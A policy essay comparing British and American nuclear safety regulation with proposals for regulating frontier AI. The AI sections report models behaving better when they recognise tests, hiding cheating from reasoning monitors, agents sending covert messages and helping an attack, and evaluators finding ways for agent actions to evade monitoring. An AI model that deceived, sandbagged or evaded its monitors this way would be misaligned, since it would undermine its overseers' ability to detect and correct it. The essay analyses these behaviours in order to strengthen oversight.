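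An AI regulator could copy most of this and recruit people from cybersecurity or aviation safety. But ONR's recruits learn from colleagues who have assessed many safety cases, and a new regulator would have no such colleagues.

When ONR lacks expertise, it hires contractors. Nuclear specialists are scarce, so the same firms often work for licensees too. According to DESNZ, ONR takes precautions by telling the licensee which contractor it plans to use, asking the firm to assign people who do not work on the licensee's projects, and publishing information about the contracts. AI expertise is concentrated in even fewer organisations, so an AI regulator would need similar rules from the start.

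Licensees pay for nearly all of this. ONR records the time its staff spend on each site or application and charges the company for it. It also charges for some research and outside advice. The nuclear industry provided £98.5 million of ONR's £105.5 million income in 2025/26. A government grant, worth about 5% of the budget, covers work ONR cannot charge for, such as fire safety. The government has also promised to ensure ONR could still do its job if a major licensee ran into financial trouble. A similar promise would matter in AI, where a handful of developers would pay most of the fees.

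Parliament made the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) responsible for its own decisions, and ministers cannot direct it in a particular case. Until 2026, its sponsor in government was the Department for Work and Pensions. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) cited this as a protection for ONR's independence, because DESNZ is responsible for energy supply. In July 2026, the government announced that sponsorship would move to DESNZ on 1 August. The legal bar on directing individual decisions is separate from sponsorship, but the department that wants more nuclear power will now oversee ONR's governance and provide its grant.

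### How a safety case goes wrong

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the safety case's failings in a review published in 2009. ONR's guide for inspectors reproduces his list of 12 common shortcomings in safety cases and tells inspectors to read the relevant chapters of the review.

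The most basic fault was that people set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. Haddon-Cave called such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". The people who write them tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. Some of the other faults follow from this. People who have already decided that the aircraft is safe see no need to ask those who fly and maintain it, and they accept old design documents as evidence even though the aircraft has aged.

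Other faults came from treating the document as the product. Companies hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. These consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that the safety case had followed the procedure, not whether its argument was right. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the aircraft's original safety case existed, and it was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at the manufacturer's offices.

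ONR also reproduces seven safety-case traps described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" case, whose authors explain away a defect because a redesign would cost too much. Another is the elaborate diagram of claims and evidence, which can make weak reasoning look rigorous. Kelly also warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

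A regulator therefore can't judge a case by whether it has all the expected parts. One practical check is to ask the people who run the system what the case requires of them. ONR added another in June 2026, when it told inspectors to expect that a licensee will disclose where it has used AI to write or analyse a safety case and will check the results properly. These expectations will matter even more for AI developers, who can have their own models produce thousands of fluent pages with very little effort.

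### AI safety cases so far

Research on safety cases for frontier AI grew quickly from 2024, but most published examples are sketches or templates for hypothetical systems. They rely mainly on three kinds of argument.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses an inability argument, that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. AISI researchers published a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might try to cause harm but claims that monitoring and restrictions would stop it. AISI researchers have sketched one for a model working inside an AI company. In a third kind of argument, the developer claims that the model can be trusted because it has no harmful aims.

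In 2025, Anthropic came closer to a safety case for a real model with a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, and monitoring. METR reviewed the report, so an outsider could challenge the reasoning, but no official had to accept it before Anthropic could use or sell the model.

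Arguments that a model is incapable of causing serious harm are the easiest to test, but they stop being true as models improve. Developers then have to argue that safeguards will prevent harm or that the model will behave safely, and both claims are harder to establish.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that this research has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the established practice. Their main complaint is that, in most AI examples, the developer argues for safety only after building and testing a model, on the grounds that the tests found nothing bad enough to prevent release. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but their case for safety rests on design decisions they made and recorded years earlier. An AI developer could likewise record why it left certain biological data out of training,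 or why it chose a design whose reasoning people can read.

Another complaint is that some AI cases go straight from a claim to the evidence. In the AISI cyber template, Feakins and colleagues found test results directly under a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between to explain why the tests represent the attacks people might really attempt. Without that argument, a regulator could agree that the model failed every test and still not know whether the claim was true.

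Feakins and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled which harms an AI safety case should cover. A nuclear inspector rarely has to start with that question. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who would decide.

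The complaints about timing and missing arguments are convincing, though OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases during reinforcement learning partly addresses the one about timing. The paper is less persuasive when it argues that a separate safety case for pre-training would break up the assessment of a complex system. AI safety cases could follow ONR's practice, in which successive stages of a plant's life have separate safety cases, but each must build on the last and pass on any assumptions that later stages depend on.

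Feakins and colleagues give their own example, which covers two hazards: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The structure is an improvement, but the evidence comes from published research on various models, so the example cannot show whether such a case would succeed for any particular model.

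The paper also leaves open how much safety is enough. It notes that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a tiny chance of it would dominate a risk assessment. It suggests that the British duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable eases this problem. That seems doubtful, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so a developer could never justify refusing a further safeguard. A government would first have to say what probability of catastrophe it would tolerate, and people disagree widely about that.

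Some researchers doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues that they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case supports Greenblatt's worry, since it went wrong in an industry that had used safety cases for years. Better technique would help AI developers, but they would still have an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion.

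### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research has warned that an AI model may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, so its test results can mislead even if the developer reports them honestly. Fuel cladding does not present this problem, because a sample fails at the same temperature inside or outside a laboratory.

Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

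Recognising a test matters because it seems to change how models behave. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to follow rules against covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking instructions. The rate of such misconduct fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model, which Feakins and colleagues cite as an example of reducing risk. But models also misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

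More testing does not correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The developer will then observe misbehaviour in about 1% of its tests. Running ten times as many tests will measure that 1% more precisely, but the true figure will still be five times as high. To correct the estimate, a regulator would need to know how often the model recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour. It could ask for results from tests built out of real work, or for records of use within the company. Both would help, but users' privacy limits what a developer can share, and records of use don't exist until the model is in use.

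### Reasoning that people can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of misconduct. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues tested how well monitors could detect a model cheating on programming tasks. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cases, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%.

The same experiment showed how developers could lose this advantage. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. Their paper therefore recommended that developers avoid training directly on the content of the model's reasoning, even though this leaves some bad reasoning uncorrected.

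Written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The questions were fairly short, and it might be harder for a model to leave out steps it needs for a long, difficult task. But a regulator could not treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as proof that nothing suspicious had happened.

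All these experiments used models from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages do not describe current models. A regulator would have to ask for new measurements for each model, and again after any training that might have changed how it reasons. ONR, by contrast, can apply the same knowledge of graphite to several reactors over decades.

These weaknesses most undermine arguments that a model can be trusted. They also weaken control arguments if the monitors depend on written reasoning. Control arguments are stronger where a barrier would work whatever the model intended, for instance if the computer has no physical connection to the internet. Participants in ONR's first AI sandbox wanted a strong container around the robot arms for this reason. A regulator with little confidence in the tests could still release a hold point if the developer showed that the barriers would be enough.

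### What the AI Security Institute could contribute

If Britain created an AI regulator, AISI would be the obvious place to look for staff. In 2025, it had more than 100 technical staff and an entirely government-funded budget of about £66 million a year. It advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, well above the pay in ONR's advertisement, though leading AI companies offer much more.

AISI has more experience to draw on than ONR's founders had. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced models for their abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for the strength of their safeguards. It had found a general method of getting round the safeguards of every system it had tested for this. It could also measure progress in safeguards. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find such a method rose from about ten minutes to more than seven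 hours.

AISI has far fewer people than ONR, but it deals with a handful of developers, whereas ONR oversees dozens of sites. The bigger difference is that ONR's inspectors examine a company's staffing, maintenance and management, and decide whether all the evidence together justifies the next step. AISI's researchers are good at discovering what a model can do and at breaking its defences, but AISI would need to recruit or train people for the inspectors' broader work.

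AISI's legal position is also much weaker than ONR's, since its tests are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. It is part of the government's technology department, which also promotes the AI industry, and it lacks ONR's statutory protection against ministers' directions. If AISI were given the power to block models, its researchers might have to judge safety cases that used methods they had helped to develop, unless a separate team did the judging, as ONR promised for its sandboxes.

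### Whether nuclear regulators began without standards

Supporters of the British method can reply that nuclear regulators also had to learn as they went. A government that waits for settled standards before it regulates may not act until after a serious accident, and the standards may never develop unless a regulator asks for evidence.

The early history largely bears this out. In October 1957, when Britain had no independent nuclear regulator, a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. Parliament passed the first licensing Act in 1959, when companies were already building the first commercial nuclear power stations. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the nuclear safety case to 1965. The inspectorate had licensed power stations for almost twenty years before it published its first Safety Assessment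 Principles in 1979.

Those inspectors could, however, draw on engineers' long experience of steel, concrete and pressure vessels, and on the limits on radiation exposure that international experts had been recommending since before the war. Britain had also been running military reactors since about 1950. The nine commercial stations that opened between 1962 and 1971 were all of the same general type, cooled by carbon dioxide gas, so a lesson from one usually applied to the rest.

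Problems also tended to develop slowly. In the late 1960s, engineers found that the hot gas was corroding steel parts in these reactors faster than predicted. The operators lowered the temperature and accepted a permanent loss of output. They had time to inspect the parts, discuss the results with the inspectorate and change how they ran the plants before anything failed disastrously. Dialogue worked well there because corrosion takes years, but the attack on Hugging Face developed within days.

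The early regulators could not calculate the chance of a major accident with much confidence, so the government put the first commercial stations far from large towns. The distance limited the harm from anything people had misunderstood while they gained experience. The government relaxed the policy only in 1968, after designers had moved to thick concrete pressure vessels, and then allowed reactors near places such as Hartlepool.

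An AI regulator could begin in the same way. It could first release a hold only for a few users running short tasks on computers with no outside connection, then widen the permission as evidence accumulated. This would let it start work before it had an equivalent of ONR's principles. But a remote site protected the public whatever went wrong inside the reactor, whereas a capable model may find a way out of its isolation. The regulator would therefore need strong evidence from the start that the isolation would hold, even if it accepted weaker evidence about the model itself.

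## How the United States licenses reactors and posts inspectors at them

A new AI regulator might find it easier to write specific rules and check that developers follow them than to judge each developer's own safety argument. American nuclear regulation is closer to this rule-based approach than British regulation is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes detailed technical rules for the country's roughly 95 power reactors and keeps its own inspectors at every plant full time, whereas ONR's inspectors visit the sites they oversee.

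### Two routes to a licence

Until Vogtle 3 in Georgia started up in 2023, every American power reactor had gone through a two-step procedure. The company first applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis of a design that may be unfinished. NRC staff check the analysis against the regulations and a published review plan. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gives its own opinion. During construction, the company completes the design and submits a final safety analysis with its application for an operating licence, which it needs to run the reactor.

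The company therefore has to build the plant before it knows whether it will be allowed to run it. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant in New York. The state and county refused to help plan an evacuation, licensing was delayed for years, and the plant closed without ever operating commercially.

In 1989, the NRC added a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation and settles most questions before building starts. The company can base its application on a design the NRC has already certified. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with criteria for passing. One entry for Vogtle's type of reactor requires the company to install components that hold their pressure. The company tests them by filling them with water under pressure, and passes if a report concludes that the results meet the American Society of Mechanical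 Engineers' code. The list for Vogtle 3 had 398 entries. The company reports on each entry to the NRC, whose inspectors check a sample. It may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion.

The ban on loading fuel is a hold point, and Vogtle's owners knew most of the conditions for releasing it when they got their licence in 2012. At Hinkley Point C, ONR and the licensee settled many such conditions during the project. But a company with a combined licence has to build what the licence describes. In 2012, the reinforcing steel for the base of Vogtle 3 turned out to differ from the approved design, and the company had to get a licence amendment before pouring the concrete in March 2013.

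### Operating limits and public hearings

An American operating licence includes technical specifications, which correspond to the operating rules under Britain's LC23. The specifications limit temperatures, pressures and leaks, and list the equipment that must work, how often to test it and what to do if it fails. For example, if one emergency diesel generator breaks down, the standard specification for a common type of reactor gives the operator 72 hours to repair it or start shutting the reactor down.

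Members of the public can challenge a licence application at a hearing if they show that the plant could affect them and raise a specific dispute, called a contention. A board, usually of three judges, hears the evidence. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. British law gives the public no similar hearing before ONR. An opponent can ask a court to review ONR's decision, but the judge will normally consider whether ONR acted lawfully, not whether the plant is safe.

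American hearings have often taken years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). New rules apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. Hearings must start as soon as practicable, and the NRC expects to finish most in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Challengers must now identify the legal requirement behind their contention, which is easier where the rules are specific. A neighbour can point out that an application omits a test the regulations require, but someone who thinks a company should have reduced risk further has to dispute its engineering judgement.

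### Inspectors who work at the plant

In the early 1970s, federal inspectors travelled from regional offices and had so little time on site that they relied heavily on companies' records, according to an NRC paper from that decade. A trial that began in 1974 posted two inspectors near four sites. The commissioners approved the idea in 1977 and started with 20 sites, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the NRC sped up the programme. By 1981, every operating site had a resident inspector (Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*).

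Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. In 2022, the NRC had about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. A resident inspector might read the operators' log in the control room, watch a pump test, walk through part of the plant and check whether the company has fixed an earlier fault. Workers can also bring safety concerns directly to the inspector. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the public can read the resulting assessments in quarterly reports.

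Federal regulations require the company to give resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. The company's staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Resident inspectors move around the plant without an escort and find documents themselves.

When the programme was new, Congress worried that one inspector could not know enough about every technical subject, and that daily contact with the company might make inspectors less objective (NRC). The NRC sends specialists from its regional offices to fill gaps in expertise. To protect objectivity, it limits residents to seven years at a plant, discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with those employees.

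### How a finding affects the plant

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, the NRC uses inspectors' findings to decide how closely to watch each plant. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, lists the seven areas the process covers. Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping safety systems ready, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. The other three are radiation protection for workers, radiation protection for the public, and security.

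An inspector who finds a problem first decides whether it is more than minor. If it is, NRC staff give it a colour. For many reactor problems, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the chance of core damage over a year.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
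| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

In an invented example, a reactor normally has a 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, which would rise to 6 in 100,000 without a certain pump. If the pump was out of order for one month, the added risk is a twelfth of 4 in 100,000, or about 3 in a million, so the finding is white. Companies also report indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, which the NRC colours in a similar way. A plant that accumulates white or worse results gets extra inspections and attention from more senior officials, and in the worst cases the NRC can keep it shut.

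### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. They found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel beside it. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, still held in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* traces the damage mainly to a leak through the cracked nozzle. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction, and the acid stayed behind when the water boiled off.

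During the refuelling outage in 2000, a resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid, which a 2004 GAO report reproduces. Shortly before that outage, the NRC had decided to cut its on-site inspectors by about 20%, a decision the campaign group Public Citizen protested in *NRC's Reduction in Nuclear Reactor Inspection Staff Poses Dangers* (2000). But an inspector did see the picture, so a shortage of people on site does not fully explain the failure.

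Understanding the picture was harder, because the NRC and the industry expected deposits on the hot lid to be dry crystals that would do little harm. Few NRC staff knew that tests had shown acid solution from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel in a year. The technical specifications typically allowed up to a gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources, but a far smaller leak, too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly, could do this damage.

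The NRC also had a chance to act in 2001, after operators found serious cracks at a similar plant. It asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the reactor down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002 after FirstEnergy sent more information. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

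The task force concluded that the NRC and the company could have prevented the damage. It found that the NRC had accepted several important industry assumptions without checking them. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records 51 recommendations, of which senior managers endorsed all but two. In 2003, the NRC ordered operators of this general type of reactor to inspect their vessel lids at set intervals, and it later added detailed requirements to its regulations. It continued to monitor FirstEnergy's safety culture and by 2009 was satisfied that the company had dealt with its organisational problems (NRC).

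The new rule specifically required operators to look for leaks, which they had previously only been expected in general terms to notice. It was a good use of a prescriptive rule, but the NRC could write it only once people understood the danger. Someone with full access to an AI company could similarly see the first signs of a new problem and not recognise them. OpenAI's staff noticed agents' unauthorised messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

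### One safety limit in both countries

Both regulators want the metal tubes around nuclear fuel to survive if a reactor loses its cooling water. Since 1974, NRC regulations have limited the tubes to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in such an accident and allowed no more than 17% of their thickness to oxidise. An American applicant must show by calculation that its reactor would stay within these limits.

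No British licence condition specifies a temperature. The company proposes its own limit and justifies it with evidence. It would probably choose a figure close to 1,200°C, because ONR expects companies to follow recognised standards or explain why they haven't. An American and a British applicant may therefore do much the same calculations.

The countries differ more when the science changes. Later research found that after a long time in a reactor, tubes can become brittle with less oxidation than the American rule allows. An ONR inspector could raise this finding at the next review of a safety case. The NRC checked that existing plants had enough margin, but it also had to change its regulation. It proposed a replacement in 2014 and had not finalized it ten years later.

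The contrast is one of degree, because some American rules state goals. The general design criteria, for example, require enough margin to protect the fuel but leave the figures to the designer. Many plants can also use the current risk to calculate how long equipment may stay out of service, instead of following a fixed limit like the 72 hours for a generator.

American applicants usually know better in advance what will satisfy the regulator than British applicants, who learn much of this by talking to ONR. Even so, American licensing has not always been quick. The NRC took nearly four years to license Vogtle 3 and 4, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026).

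Britain's approach has the advantage for unfamiliar designs. Many NRC rules assume that ordinary water cools the reactor, so a company with a different design may need exemptions. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has called these exemptions "inefficient", "not predictable" and "not clear" (Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). ONR can apply the same goals to any reactor, but the company then has to work out what evidence would show that its design meets them.

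The NRC puts much of its experts' knowledge into rules and guides that less experienced colleagues can apply, while ONR depends more on experts' judgement in each case. Written rules preserve some of an expert's knowledge after the expert retires, but they are less useful for a hazard the expert had never considered.

### Rewriting the American rules

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order sets deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on licence renewals, enforced by limits on the fees the NRC can recover (Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026)). By December 2026, the NRC had completed some of the changes and was still working on others.

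The NRC's regulations now include Part 53, a set of rules that Congress asked for in 2019. It offers a licensing route for any type of reactor and relies more on estimates of risk than the older rules do. The NRC has already proposed amending it. The 553-page proposal, from July 2026, would also change both older licensing routes and rules on siting, emergency planning and quality assurance. Nieh hoped that the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

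A final NRC rule of October 2026 lets applicants for commercial reactor licences use test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the energy or defence departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that critics feared this could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and had not lowered any standard.

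The NRC's expert advisory committee will have a smaller role from 1 February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and no longer regularly review the NRC's research (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)).

Supporters can point to one early success. In September 2026, the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after a 14-month review that finished four months ahead of schedule. But a construction permit leaves many questions for the operating licence review, so it is too early to tell whether the whole procedure has become faster.

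The NRC is making these changes with fewer people. Its staff fell from 2,957 to 2,477 between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO figures cited in a Freedom Bunker article that defends the reforms. GAO reported that most of the officials and outside parties it consulted were not worried about safety or delays. Commissioner Bradley Crowell is more worried, and told senators in May that the NRC had lost its "most experienced folks" (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*).

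Inspectors will also spend less time at the plants. King's staff proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, while keeping two resident inspectors at each site. The commissioners approved the plan in March 2026 with some changes. They kept a team inspection of how companies correct their own problems, which the staff had wanted to drop from the routine programme. But they cut the new engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

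The staff's case is that plants have become safer. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60%, and unplanned shutdowns roughly halved. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, as saying that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning "don't yield a lot of findings" because companies manage these areas well.

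That is a reasonable argument for moving inspectors to more dangerous subjects, but a weaker one for cutting the total amount of inspection, because the plants improved while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year. Companies may also take more care when they expect a visit, even if the inspector finds nothing. King acknowledges that the NRC may miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice declining safety.

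The plan reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the kind of damage found at Davis-Besse. It also changes which problems count as minor, so many faults that have had no actual effect yet will no longer appear as findings in public reports, although companies must still correct them. Early signs like the acid on the lid might then attract less attention. The NRC's Midwest office, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the staff's paper.

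Some critics think the NRC's loss of independence matters more than the hours. The White House budget office can now review its safety rules, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Nilsen that Trump's orders had "essentially broken" that independence.

### What AI regulation could borrow

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) draw on three American regulators, the NRC and the agencies for aircraft and medicines, to discuss government approval for training an AI model, publishing its weights and offering access to it. From the NRC they take the separate construction permit and operating licence, and the requirement to build in protection against accidents. For AI, they suggest isolating a model's computers from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights out.

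They do not borrow resident inspectors, technical specifications, or the list of tests with agreed pass marks. *Certified Safe* proposes something like the list of tests, but takes it from aviation. Mark and Scher also warn that American rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. The NRC's long effort to update its limits on fuel tubes supports that concern.

A few entries in the style of a combined licence for Larch, the imaginary model in the schedule of hold points, illustrate what a government could prescribe. The figures are invented.

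| Commitment | Test | Pass mark | Ready to prescribe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can stop any training run | Unannounced drill | All activity ends within ten minutes | Yes |
| Nobody can copy the weights alone | One authorised employee tries | The system refuses and alerts security | Yes |
| Larch cannot reach the internet | Outside experts attack the isolation for two weeks | They find no way out | Partly, as methods of attack keep improving |
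| Larch cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon | Beginners attempt related, harmless tasks with its help | They do no better than with a search engine | Partly, as experts may disagree about which tasks are representative |
| Larch does not deceive its developer | No reliable test | None | No |

The first two entries concern staff and equipment, which the developer controls and which do not change completely with every model. A government could write both entries into law now, and inspectors would not need to understand how Larch reasons to check compliance.

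Rules about what a model can do would go out of date much faster. *Certified Safe* notes that no model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. By 2024, the best models had overtaken human experts. A law that defined a dangerous model by its MMLU score would soon have covered nearly every new model. The NRC's temperature limit has been usable for half a century because the metal does not change.

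The choice between rules and principles can therefore differ from one requirement to the next, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. They generally prefer principles, partly because they assume that regulators still lack expertise and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. A government could immediately prescribe emergency stops, access controls and record-keeping, and set goals for a model's behaviour. It could then turn a goal into a rule once a test for it had worked on several generations of models.

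A rule can be stable and measurable but still limit the wrong thing. A leak well within Davis-Besse's limit could corrode through the reactor's lid. Similarly, a developer might keep its model's unauthorised messages below a permitted number while a handful of them helped agents break into another company. The regulator would still need the power to stop work over a danger its rules did not mention.

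## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, much as the NRC's inspectors work at nuclear plants. They are supposed to have nearly the same access to a company's systems, staff and records as its employees. The evaluators who have agreed terms with OpenAI come from private research organisations and are there because the company invited them.

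### From a pilot to a pledge

Anthropic tried placing an outside evaluator inside the company in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the results. By changing a single setting, the evaluator could make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the monitors would probably miss it. Another bug left the helper agents that a main agent can start unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. METR considered the first flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so someone testing the model from outside would probably never have found it.

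On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team continuously, whatever its rivals did. The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the team's reports, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed more general support.

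President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor who only checked that a company followed its own procedures might satisfy the accord, but would do much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

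Amodei has since said that Anthropic has started working with evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's evaluators have published many of their terms, so outsiders can compare those terms with the pledge.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI had run a pilot before Altman's pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August to attack its monitoring system, separately from their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions and use all their user's permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. They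 announced their findings on 22 October, but OpenAI may have known about the flaws and fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
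- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Within that run and the agreed access, METR decides what to look for. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitors.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models.
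- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs.

Transluce's task matters because a developer's own tests can miss a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic model that had learned to pursue high scores. The company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, even though it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

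Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

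### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo's assignment most resembles the way ONR examines a safety case, because it starts from statements that OpenAI would have to defend. Apollo Research had argued that outsiders should either assess training runs themselves or verify what developers say about safety. At OpenAI it will test four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine what its developer intends:

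1. Training did not give the model an incentive to attempt it.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can check the first claim against training data, saved copies of the model and records of how staff responded to problems. Checking the third requires records of what models did for employees. The fourth affects how much the other evidence is worth, because finding nothing in the records proves little if a model can plan subversion without writing down anything suspicious.

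Working from a list of claims makes the assessment manageable, but evaluators may miss problems outside the list. Before July, OpenAI's leaders did not know that agents were using a software service as a message board, so the company would have been unlikely to list a claim about it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to investigate widely enough to find problems nobody anticipated. METR's freedom to set its own priorities partly allows this, but only within one training run. ONR's inspectors assess the licensee's claims and can also examine anything else on the site that bears on nuclear safety.

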